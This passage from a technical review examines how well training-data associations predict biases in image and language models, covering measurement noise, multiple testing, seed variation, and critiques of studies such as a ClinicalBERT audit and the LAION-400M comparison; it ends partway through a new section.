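TCAV scores higher than both versions of BAGEL on cats and dogs, and it ties with the JS version on foxes. BAGEL does better on huskies and on skin lesions. The result for MonuMAI is unclear, because four of the 20 figures in the paper's summary table differ from the averages of its detailed results. TCAV scores slightly higher than the JS version in the summary (0.885 and 0.883) but lower in the detailed results.

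Chorna and colleagues describe TCAV as less stable than BAGEL, and the husky results support this. TCAV's recall is 0.60 in the best block but averages 0.36 over all blocks. The recall of BAGEL's F1 version drops less, from 0.88 to 0.73. The sparse autoencoder's average recall is 0.14, which is below chance.

The concept lists make the scores harder to interpret. "Forest", "mountain" and "wood" appear in the husky graph but not in the published list for that dataset, so the methods may have had more concepts to choose from than the list shows, which would lower chance recall. The list for dogs includes both "wagging-tailed" and "tail-wagging". Neither black nor white is on the list for cats and dogs, although colour is that dataset's only deliberate bias. Many of the other concepts, such as a wolf's yellow eyes or long muzzle, are features a classifier ought to use.

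### Why recall of dataset biases is a weak test

A method scores higher on recall when it returns the biases in the labels, which is a fair measure only if the network learned them. Network A was trained on data with a 20-point gap for snow, but its predictions don't depend on snow. If snow were among the five strongest biases in its dataset, a method that correctly left it out would lose a fifth of its recall. The test also gives no credit for finding a bias that the labels lack, even though red edges are meant to show such biases.

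A program that ignored the network and copied the label table would have a recall of 1. An unweighted probe scored on its own training images comes close to doing this. Balanced weights prevent an exact copy because they can change the order of the concepts, but the averages may still depend mostly on the labels. In MonuMAI, the recall of BAGEL's F1 version was 0.80 in every block of all eight networks, while TCAV's average over the blocks ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 depending on the network. If BAGEL's score came from the labels, we would expect it to be identical for AlexNet and ResNeXt101 in every block, as it was, although the networks may also have learned the same things.

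Chorna and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that detecting a concept in a network's representations doesn't confirm that the network uses it, that the dataset's biases may not affect the model, and that the model may have further biases of its own. They claim only that a good method should recover at least some of the biases in the data, not that the method with the highest recall is the best.

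Even that modest requirement can fail if a network has learned something else. In the CelebA networks that Vitry and colleagues studied, the directions that affected the predictions corresponded only weakly to gender, the labelled attribute. A stricter test would use networks whose reliance on each concept is known in advance, including some that ignore a strong association in their training data. It would count both false and missed detections.

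## Statistical errors that look like a learned bias

Class weights, base rates and prediction thresholds can make a model look more biased than its data. Noisy estimates, selective reporting, or a mismatch between the two things compared can do the same, even when the formulas are right.

### Noise in either table

Suppose a network reproduces every association in its training data exactly. A researcher estimates the class gaps in the data from 200 husky and 200 wolf photographs, so each estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 8 points across concepts, the estimates have a variance of 8² + 4² = 80. The reliability of the estimates, which is the share of this variance that reflects real differences between concepts, is 64/80 = 0.8.

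Noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the errors in the two tables are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of label table × reliability of model table)

If the measures of association in the data and in the model have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a perfect relationship between the true associations gives a correlation of √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.75 and an R² of 0.56. The other 44% of the variation in the model's measured associations is all noise, though a reader might conclude that it came from somewhere other than the data. The correlation expected from a model that reproduces its data perfectly, here 0.75, is called the noise ceiling.

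Noise in the label table also flattens the regression line. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, states that the observed slope equals the true slope times the reliability of the predictor. The network in the example would have a slope of 0.8, which looks like attenuation. A network that amplified every association by 25% would have a slope of 1 and seem to reproduce its data. Noise in the model's table scatters the points but doesn't change the expected slope.

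To estimate reliability, a researcher can measure the same associations twice and correlate the results. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, did this with five versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about 923 occupations. The scores from two versions had a correlation of only about 0.60.

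Averaging over several training runs raises reliability. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ], so averaging five runs would raise reliability from 0.60 to 0.88. With a label table of reliability 0.8, the noise ceiling would rise from 0.69 to 0.84. Differences between runs count as noise only if the claim is about a dataset or a training method. An audit of one network should include the associations specific to that network.

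In practice, dividing the observed correlation by the noise ceiling often fails to recover the true correlation. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied this correction to two scores of how hard a training image is to learn. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible, because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Across all 50,000 images, this raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. However, in simulations with 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, the rule allowed no correction in 87% of runs.

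Many association tables have fewer than 50 concepts, so it is often safer to report the observed correlation next to the noise ceiling. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives a conservative method for calculating the uncertainty of a corrected correlation in small samples.

### Regression to the mean

Students with extremely high marks on a midterm will, on average, get less extreme marks on the final exam. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* uses this example to explain regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated. The top midterm marks probably included some good luck, which doesn't carry over to the final.

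The same thing happens when a researcher studies only the strongest associations. If the gaps average zero and follow a normal distribution, the expected true gap is the observed gap times the reliability. Suppose again that the network reproduces its data exactly, and that the reliability is 0.8 for the labels and 0.7 for the model.

| How the researcher picks concepts | Average gap in the labels | Average gap in the model | Apparent effect |
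|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap of 30 points in the labels | 30 | 24 | Attenuation by 6 points |
| Observed gap of 30 points in the model | 21 | 30 | Amplification by 9 points |

Because of regression to the mean, an auditor who picks out a model's most alarming associations and then checks them against the data will tend to find amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* reported more amplification for activities with a stronger gender imbalance in the training labels. Regression to the mean can't explain that result, because selecting activities by their labels makes the model's associations look weaker relative to the data.

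*MUSE (2025)*, a paper on the design of experiments, lists two kinds of remedy for effects selected because they are large: shrinking the estimates towards the average, and using confidence intervals that account for the selection. With enough photographs, a simpler remedy is to pick the concepts using one half and measure both associations on the other half.

### Many cells, and cells that move together

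If a researcher tests 40 concepts at the 5% level and the model has changed none of the associations, about two will still appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/40, and counts the first k results as significant. Both corrections need the full number of tests, including those without a significant result.

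Cells in an association table are rarely independent. Suppose the 40 concepts form ten groups of four near-synonyms, such as snow, ice, frost and winter. The chance of at least one false finding falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%, but false findings now come in groups of four. Significant results for snow, ice, frost and winter may then look like four independent confirmations when they all come from the same chance fluctuation.

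A permutation test can account for both problems. The researcher swaps the true class and the network's prediction in about half of the photographs, chosen at random, then recalculates the whole table of differences and records the largest one. The researcher repeats this a thousand times. A difference in the original data counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each photograph keeps all its concepts, so snow and ice stay correlated in the shuffled data. Li and Ni similarly use the largest statistic to build intervals that hold for many comparisons at once.

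### Different images on the two sides

In the earlier seasonal example, snow was 20 points more common with huskies over the whole year but more common with wolves in each season. Suppose a researcher tests a network on new photographs, and half of each animal's photographs were taken in winter. If the seasonal rates are unchanged, snow appears in 30% of the husky photographs and 34% of the wolf photographs. Even if the network labels every photograph correctly, its predictions will show a gap of −4 points, compared with +20 in the training labels, and it will seem to have reversed the association.

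Comparing the predictions with the labels of the new photographs gives the correct difference of zero. A separate comparison of the two sets of labels shows how much the photographs changed.

The mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found between training captions and prompts also affected a later version of Stable Diffusion. Matching the captions reduced that model's average amplification from 12.07 to 3.59 percentage points. The choice of probe images can also change which concepts appear to explain a network's predictions. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one network's predictions of "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one probe set, but were toys and roads with another.

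### One model behind both tables

Suppose 20% of the photographs of each animal show snow, but CLIP wrongly labels white fur as snow in 10% of the husky photographs without snow. CLIP's labels then put snow in 28% of husky photographs and 20% of wolf photographs. A calibrated probe trained on these labels gives the same averages, so the error appears in both the label table and the probe table. The same could happen with BAGEL. If the network under study was built from CLIP, its activations may contain the same error, in which case the two tables will also agree on new photographs.

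The effect on a correlation depends on the size of the shared errors. Even if the true associations in the two tables are unrelated, the expected correlation is

correlation of the errors × √[(1 − first reliability) × (1 − second reliability)]

If the errors in two measures have a correlation of 0.6, they add 0.15 to the observed correlation when the measures' reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, and 0.30 when both reliabilities are 0.5. Li and Ni found an error correlation of 0.28 between their two difficulty scores when both came from the same training run, so they took each score from a different run.

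Seshadri and colleagues classified the gender of faces with CLIP, part of which Stable Diffusion also uses to process its prompts. They kept only images for which CLIP was at least 90% confident, which removes doubtful cases but not confident mistakes. *ECCV Caption (2022)* points out that human checks of the labels help less if a model chooses which labels people see. The random samples recommended earlier are therefore safer.

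### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ in bias because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each to recognise two attributes in CelebA faces, a big nose and youth. The designs ranked consistently by average precision, but their 95% intervals for bias amplification overlapped, so they drew no conclusion about which design was fairer. Changing the ratio of majority to minority examples made a clear difference.

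Checking whether two scores' intervals overlap is a cautious test of whether the scores differ. The intervals for 0.010 ± 0.004 and 0.016 ± 0.004 overlap, but the difference between the scores is 0.006 ± 0.0057, which just excludes zero. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is a better test.

Wang and Russakovsky also surveyed fairness papers from three leading conferences. They took the first 25 search results from each and dropped papers where error bars would not be relevant. Of the remaining 48 papers, 25 reported at least one fairness result without error bars.

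In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) traced most of the variation in fairness between training runs to the order of the examples. They trained small networks to predict income from US census data, with 50 runs per setting. Fairness varied widely when only the order changed, and much less when only the initial weights changed. The F1 score barely changed, so a stable overall score is little evidence that a bias measure is stable. Fairness also changed between passes through the data within a single run, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest using that variation to estimate the variation between runs with little computation.

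Older language models also varied between training runs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning (2020)*, one run produced a model that closely followed US statistics on gender and occupation, while another produced a model that followed them much less. *The MultiBERTs (2021)* reports a gender bias score of 0.45 ± 0.11 across versions of BERT with different seeds. If the seed had made no difference, the spread would have been ± 0.05.

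Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested ten versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They used pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The share of pairs in which the model favored the stereotypical sentence varied by 3.94 percentage points overall, but by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. A cell in an association table is more like one of these categories than the total, so it may also vary widely between seeds.

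Some measures vary much less across seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States (2026)* measures how further training shifts bias in a language model's activations. Across three seeds, the average shift had a standard deviation of 0.013 with one dataset and 0.024 with another. The average shifts for the two datasets differed by 0.38, which is clearly too much for seeds to explain.

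The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a measure varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two networks trained once each must differ by about 8.3 points to be told apart. With five runs each, about 4.4 points is enough. Averaging across runs also helps reveal broader patterns, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* found for cognitive biases in language models trained with three seeds.

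### The ClinicalBERT audit

Several of these errors may affect a recent audit of ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) inserted descriptions such as "black male" before the word "patient" in 98 sentences from the notes. Soetan then hid a word such as "agitated", "refused" or "requested", recorded the probability the model gave to the hidden word, and compared the probabilities for seven combinations of race and gender with those for "white male".

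To measure bias in the data, Soetan calculated how often each word appears in notes about patients of each race. He called a finding "bias amplification" if the difference in the model had the opposite sign to the difference in the notes. This was true of 21 of the 32 findings he describes as significant. He concluded the biases are mostly "model-generated" and that rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove them.

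If the signs in the model and the notes were unrelated, about half of the findings would have opposite signs. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the probability of a result at least as far from half as the observed one, in either direction, if each sign were a coin toss.

| Findings | Opposite signs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 of 32 | 0.11 |
| Black patients | 12 of 15 | 0.035 |
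| Words for patients' agency, such as "requested" | 7 of 8 | 0.07 |

The overall result is therefore consistent with the signs being unrelated. The result for Black patients is stronger, but it is the most extreme of the results for three racial groups, and multiplying its p-value by three to correct for this gives about 0.11. For Asian patients, only 3 of 9 findings had opposite signs.

Even unrelated signs would be evidence against faithful reproduction if the differences in the notes were large and well measured, but many are small or poorly measured. "Agitated" appears 4.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about White patients and 4.62 times in notes about Black patients. The second rate matches six uses in 13,000 words. With one fewer use, it would have been 3.85, and the sign of the difference would have reversed. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17, which suggests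 that this is the rate for a single use.

Soetan argues that because "agitated" is about equally common in both sets of notes, the data don't justify the model's lower probability for Black patients. This would be reasonable with more data, but a count of six is too small to support it, since the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 10 uses per 10,000 words. The paper also gives conflicting rates for "compliance". The word is more common in notes about Black patients in the main table (7.69, compared with 5.17), but more common in notes about White patients in an appendix (8.21, compared with 6.43). Using the appendix rates would change the result for Black patients to 11 of 15, with a p-value of 0.12.

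The number of significant findings is also unclear. The paper reports that 17 survived a correction for multiple testing, and it lists 17, but the comparison with the notes includes 32. Those 32 seem to be all 24 combinations of eight words and three racial groups from the first analysis, significant or not, plus the eight significant findings about agency. This would match the published totals of 15, 8 and 9 for the three groups.

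Among the listed findings, 13 of the 16 that can be compared with the notes have opposite signs (p = 0.02), which makes the audit's case look stronger than the full count does. But the notes give only one rate per race, so findings for Black men and Black women are compared with the same rate. Counting each combination of word and race once leaves 11 comparisons, 9 of which have opposite signs (p = 0.07).

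These 11 aren't independent either. Of the 12 words in the main table, 10 are more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. If inserting "black male" or "black female" made the model less confident about whatever word came next, most of those words would appear to contradict the notes. Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the training text. The probability of "presented" rose for Black women, so a general drop can't be the whole explanation, but testing neutral words such as "slept" would show how large the drop is.

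Soetan also seems to have corrected for multiple testing using only the tests that were already significant. The largest of the 17 p-values is 0.050, and it stays significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only if the total number of tests is 17. The full word lists allow for 119 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would leave only three significant findings. The published statistics imply that each test used between 5 and 20 sentences, far fewer than 98.

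Finally, a model that reverses an association in its data has not amplified it in the usual sense. "Refused" is about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients. Amplification would have widened this difference, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. A reversal lowers the score on the directional metric described earlier.

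The reversal may also arise because the test sentences always state the patient's race, while the hospital notes may not. Soetan took race from hospital records instead. A closer comparison would use only sentences in the notes that state the patient's race. Soetan lists the use of overall word frequencies as a limitation. BERT had also learned from other text before it was trained on hospital notes, so an association missing from the notes could still come from that earlier data. The audit gives reasons to investigate how ClinicalBERT treats these words, but it doesn't show that the model created the associations itself.

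### A reporting checklist

A study that compares associations in a model with those in its data should report the following:

1. Confidence intervals for each association and for each difference between the tables, with the raw counts for rare concepts. Wang and Russakovsky recommend resampling the test set even if the model always gives the same answers. Resampling should keep together items that belong together, such as photographs of the same dog.
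2. The number of training runs and the spread between them. If only one trained model is available, the conclusions should be about that model and not about its design or training method.
3. A permutation test, with a description of what was shuffled and the total number of cells tested. Groups of related concepts should stay together in the shuffling.
4. The noise ceiling next to every correlation or R², and the reliability of the label table next to every slope.
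5. Results on a held-out probe set, using the same images for both tables and concept labels from people or from an unrelated model. The researcher should choose which concepts to highlight before looking at these images.

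## How much of a model's associations its training data predict

A researcher can check 2,000 photographs of huskies and wolves for snow by hand, but large models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images or trillions of words, and their developers rarely release that data. The few studies that have measured associations in both the training data and the model therefore rely on a small number of open datasets and the models trained on them.

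### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

The largest comparison for images is in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which covers 375.7 million captioned images, about 91% of the original collection. An object detector drew boxes around 276.8 million people in them. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels for these did not agree reliably with people's judgments. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

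Three models that take both pictures and text then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers chose 100,000 of these, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used them to train the classifier that labelled the full collection. The classifier agreed with the three models on 97.2% of held-out boxes, and with the labels in two older collections on 95% and 90%. In a check of 648 images against two human annotators, it never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". Race was harder to label, and the annotators agreed with the classifier (a kappa of 0.64) about as much as they agreed with each other (0.65).

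To measure bias in the data for a social category such as "sailor", the researchers took the images that show only women or only men and whose captions contain the word, then calculated the share that show women. The categories came from two published lists, one of social roles and occupations and the other, called So-B-IT, with many adjectives. After the researchers dropped words that appear fewer than 100 times, 2,261 categories remained from the first list and 356 from So-B-IT.

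The measure for versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M was an effect size like the one in the embedding association tests described earlier. It is the word's average similarity to images of women minus its average similarity to images of men, divided by the standard deviation of the similarities.

For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". For each word, they generated images until 100 showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, up to a limit of 500 images, and then calculated the share of women.

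For the list of roles and occupations, the training data predicted CLIP's scores with an R² of 0.71 when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. One of the three models that labelled the training data also judged the gender of people in the generated images, so its mistakes could appear in both sets of labels and raise R² slightly.

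The fit was worse for the So-B-IT words, probably because general words such as adjectives often appear in captions that have nothing to do with people. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of people who aren't white had captions containing these words.

The fit was also poor within narrow groups of words. Nearly all of 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but the correlation between the two was low across these words, as it was across 42 personality traits. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. The narrow range also contributes, because when every word leans the same way, there is little variation to predict. CLIP can therefore closely match the data on whether crime words lean male and still have a low R².

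### Where the other 30 to 40% comes from

A linear fit predicts 60–70% of the variation in gender bias from word to word in these models, though the study's abstract describes this as 60–70% of the bias itself. It would be wrong to attribute the remaining variation to the models.

Some of the unexplained variance comes from the measurement. Changing only the test images raised R² from 0.57 to 0.71. Noise lowers R² further. If a word has 100 usable captions, half of them with images of women, the standard error of its female share is 5 percentage points, and a share based on 100 generated images is just as uncertain. If the two shares had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, R² could be at most 0.72. The study's narrow confidence intervals don't rule this out, because noise lowers the expected R² itself.

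Some of the rest may come from parts of the data that the counts miss. Suppose that images captioned with "midwife" rarely show a person, but their captions often mention babies and nurses, words that usually appear with women. CLIP could then learn from the data to associate midwives with women, although the direct count for "midwife" would be too small to show it. The researchers leave such indirect associations to future work.

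The relationship is also nonlinear, although a cubic curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points over a straight line. CLIP's male bias grew disproportionately for the words with the most male images. Stable Diffusion seemed to push gender shares towards the extremes, yet many words whose training images show mostly women still produced mostly men. The model may be distorting the data, or the pattern may come from the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found between captions, which often state a person's gender, and prompts, which don't.

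Some of the 60–70% may not depend on the model's own training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which is larger than LAION-400M, and it processes prompts with part of a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on private data. Counts from LAION-400M still predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. If a word's gender balance is similar across most large web collections, the counts would also predict the bias of models that never saw LAION-400M. Repeating the comparison with such a model would show how much of the R² is specific to the training data.

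The R² of a fitted line also stays the same if a model amplifies or shifts all associations uniformly. For instance, words that appeared with about equal numbers of women and men in the data tended to be more associated with men in CLIP. A shift like this across all words would not lower R².

### An earlier comparison with word embeddings

CLIP's cosines and the data's percentages have no common unit. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) avoids this problem for word embeddings, an older kind of model that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers, or vector. The paper uses embeddings trained on Wikipedia with skip-gram with negative sampling. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this method's vectors approximate a table of the PMI between words. If the approximation were perfect, word counts alone would determine how strongly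 each vector is associated with one gender.

For a word w and a pair of gendered words x and y, such as "man" and "woman", the two quantities are

association in the embedding = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

association expected from the corpus = K × ln [P(w | x) / P(w | y)]

In the first formula, the letters stand for the words' vectors, and K is a constant that depends on x and y but not on w. Ethayarajh and colleagues averaged both quantities over ten such pairs and then took absolute values.

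| Words | Number | Expected from the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Randomly chosen others | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding added no gender association to the random words on average (p = 0.84), but it roughly doubled the association for the other two groups. The association of "nurse" with women rose from 0.190 to 1.047. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain this by indirect similarity, meaning that two words can end up close together because they share many neighbours, even if they seldom appear together. If so, the extra association still comes from patterns in the text, as with the midwives above, and the training method turns those patterns into a stronger link.

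Calculating K requires two constants that the researchers could only approximate. Wrong values would change all three groups in much the same way, so they can't explain why associations grew in only two of them. The choice of words is a bigger concern, because the gendered and stereotyped words came from lists of analogies that an earlier study had generated with another embedding. They were therefore likely to have strong associations in embeddings, which favours a finding of amplification. Absolute values also hide reversals, such as that of "architect", which leaned slightly towards women in the corpus (0.063) and towards men in the embedding (0.162).

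### Stereotypes and word counts in language models

Yahia and colleagues made a related comparison for modern language models. Their test items are pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they calculated how much more strongly the corpus associates the group with the stereotypical word:

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

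Two words counted as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. Suppose "lazy" appears 10,000 times in the corpus, 40 of them near "Italy", and "diligent" appears 5,000 times, 10 of them near "Italy". "Lazy" is then twice as likely to have "Italy" nearby (0.4% compared with 0.2%), so ΔPMI is 1 (using base-2 logarithms).

They then tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotypical sentence in pairs with a higher ΔPMI. They used 1,677 pairs from the CrowS-Pairs benchmark and 2,106 from StereoSet. The models were the one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers have published the training text and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The word counts came from samples of that text. Models assign higher probabilities to common words whichever group a sentence mentions, so Yahia and colleagues used a partial rank correlation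 that controls for word frequency and sentence length.

For both models and both benchmarks, the positive correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply early in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It then stayed fairly stable, even through the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The correlation was also positive and significant for most individual types of bias.

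The correlation appeared before OLMo 2 favoured stereotypes overall. The model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 47.7% of CrowS-Pairs items at step 2,000 and in 57.7% by step 20,000. Before any training, the figure was 46.1% overall and 20.7% for religion. An untrained model has learned no associations, so these figures must reflect the length and wording of the sentences, and 50% is not a reliable neutral value. By step 20,000 the religion score had doubled to 41.4%, although a score below 50% is usually read as a preference against stereotypes.

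These correlations don't measure how much of the bias the data predict. With 1,677 pairs, a correlation of about 0.05 would be statistically significant, with an R² of only 0.0025. The timing is also weak evidence about the cause. Across OLMo 2 checkpoints, overall bias scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.96 with a measure of general language ability, but any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly.

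### The effect of seeds and data recipes

Models trained on the same text can still differ in their measured biases. The ten models mentioned earlier, versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters, differed only in their random seeds. Their scores spanned 4 points overall but 19 points for physical appearance, which is only 14 of that category's 72 sentence pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the same as across the ten seeds. The small number of pairs doesn't fully explain the variation, because scores for disability, with 65 pairs, varied less (3.9 points). Word counts can't predict any of this variation, because all ten models had the same training data.

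Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training text. Overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Only one model was trained on each version of the text, so seeds also contributed to these differences. The standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was 1.77 points across these 25 models and 1.21 across the Pythia seeds. If the larger models vary between seeds as much as the Pythia models do, seeds account for nearly half of the variance among the 25 models (1.21²/1.77² = 0.47).

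On the same assumption, two recipes must differ by about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs or 2.3 on StereoSet for the difference to be distinguished from seed variation, and only some of the reported effects are that large.

| Change in training text | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Larger than expected from seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% of a Falcon and Common Crawl mixture by quality | CrowS-Pairs | +3.70 | Yes |
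| Keep the top 10% of the DCLM collection by quality | CrowS-Pairs | −1.85 | No |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM by educational value | CrowS-Pairs | −7.15 | Yes |
| Remove instruction data (Flan) from Dolma | CrowS-Pairs | −0.89 | No |
| Replace 75% of Dolma with DCLM | StereoSet | +2.52 | Barely |

Changing the training data could also affect gender and race bias differently. Removing Reddit from the Dolma collection brought the gender scores on both benchmarks closer to 50%, but moved the two race scores in opposite directions.

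### What later training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues used activation patching to find out which internal states the preference for stereotypes depends on. They first ran the model normally. They then added random noise to the name of the group, such as "Italy", and measured how much the preference fell. They repeated the noisy run, but restored one activation to its value in the normal run. The share of the lost preference that returned measures how much the preference depends on that activation.

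For gender, the base version of OLMo 2 showed a preference of 0.241 in the normal run, measured as an average difference in log-probability. Noise lowered it to 0.145. Restoring the first layer's activation at the group's name recovered 70% of the loss, raising the preference to about 0.21. This is evidence that the model uses the association.

They repeated this before and after post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, for three families of small models. The same positions and layers mattered in both versions. Transplanting first-layer activations from the base model into the post-trained one, or the reverse, changed the share recovered by at most 0.024. The strength of the preferences changed modestly, by between −8.9% and +14.1%. These results fit the finding that the correlation with the corpus survives post-training. However, the weights of the two versions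 were almost identical, with median cosine similarities between 0.987 and 0.9999, so it is unsurprising that the transplants worked.

The noise removed only 40% of the gender preference in this example, and between 29% and 85% across the base models and types of bias. Some of the preference may remain because the noise does not hide the group completely. Some may also be unrelated to the group, because the model gives either "lazy" or "diligent" a higher probability in any such sentence. Patching applies only to the part that the noise removes.

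*How far can bias go?* shows more change after post-training. It compares sentences about 220 occupations in Dolma with more than 3 million texts generated by versions of OLMo 7B. In the corpus, only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's output correlated strongly with the corpus but mentioned women slightly less often. Instruction tuning reduced the underrepresentation of women, but the occupations remained stereotyped. Part of the reduction may come from the prompts, because the base model completed unfinished statements while the tuned versions answered questions.

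### Diseases and demographic groups

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) found a much weaker match between the associations in training data and those in models. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. For each disease, they also ranked the groups by the scores that models trained only on the Pile gave to sentences built from ten templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America".

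White people ranked first in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked either Black or white people first for most diseases. The corpus and the models generally agreed poorly on which racial group ranked first. Hispanic people ranked second from last in the models for almost every disease, but Indigenous people ranked second from last in the corpus for 86 diseases. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both. The paper nevertheless claims in its list of contributions that differences in the corpus align with the models' scores, but its results for race hardly support this.

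The counts ignore base rates, so this is a poor test of whether models learn associations with particular diseases. Suppose that "white" appears near asthma and lupus 8,000 times each, while "Black" appears 2,000 times near asthma and 6,000 times near lupus. White people rank first for both diseases, even though Black patients are more strongly associated with lupus than with asthma. A model that always ranked white people first would match the corpus on 87 diseases without having learned anything about them. The counts for "white" also include phrases such as "white blood cells", because a program to separate the meanings was too slow for so much text. Lift or PMI would correct for base rates but not for these unrelated uses of "white".

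Official figures on actual prevalence were available for only 15 diseases. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with these figures. They usually correlated more strongly with the corpus, especially for gender, but the corpus still did not predict them well.

Later medical studies have mostly had less direct access to the training data. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compares disease associations in commonly used training datasets with the outputs of GPT-4, whose own training data are not public. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) attributes a skew in psychiatric cases to stereotypes in the training text, because the skew was large, stable and similar across models. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the models' answers rather than on counts in the text.

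*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) has better control over the data. It compares models trained on 89 billion tokens of healthcare text with models trained on general web text, and tests how a patient's demographic group affects opioid prescriptions. The patterns varied with the training text and with the model's architecture. Predictions from word counts would be the same for every architecture trained on the same text, so they can't explain the differences between architectures, some of which may come from random seeds.

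### How scale, units and the choice of words change the answer

| Model | Association in the data | Association in the model | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Women's share of images | Difference in cosine similarity | 2,261 words | R² of 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | Women's share of images | Women's share of generated images | Social categories | R² of about 0.64 |
| Word embedding | Gender lean expected from word counts | Gender lean of the vector | 432 words | Amplification for gendered and stereotyped words only |
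| OLMo 2 and Pythia | Difference in PMI | Preference for the stereotypical sentence | 3,783 sentence pairs | Positive correlation from step 2,000 |
| OLMo 7B | Women's share of gendered words | Women's share of generated texts | 220 occupations | Strong correlation, with women slightly rarer |
| Pythia and Mamba | Raw co-occurrence counts | Scores for whole sentences | 89 diseases | Poor agreement on the top racial group |

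For gender and occupation, words that lean more strongly in the data usually lean more strongly in the model across the studies. The evidence for race is thinner because the image study had too few examples and *Cross-Care* used counts that barely differ between diseases. In *Cross-Care*, the models' associations matched the corpus no better for the diseases it mentions most often than for the others, and larger models generally matched it less closely.

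The 60–70% figure depends on using a list of words that runs from strongly male to strongly female. When the list contains only crime words, the same CLIP model's associations correlate weakly with the same data. The result also depends on which gendered words define the scale. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" in an embedding association test that used "masculine" and "feminine", but more female in one that used "man" and "woman". The test gave the maximum effect size both times because it used so few words.

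Only the comparisons for Stable Diffusion, the word embedding and OLMo 7B measure the data and the model in the same unit, so only they can show whether the model amplifies associations in its training data.

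## Changing the training data to find where a bias comes from

Measuring an association in the data and in the model shows how far apart the two are, but not what caused the difference. Researchers who find a stronger association in the model often reason as follows:

1. The model associates a concept with a class.
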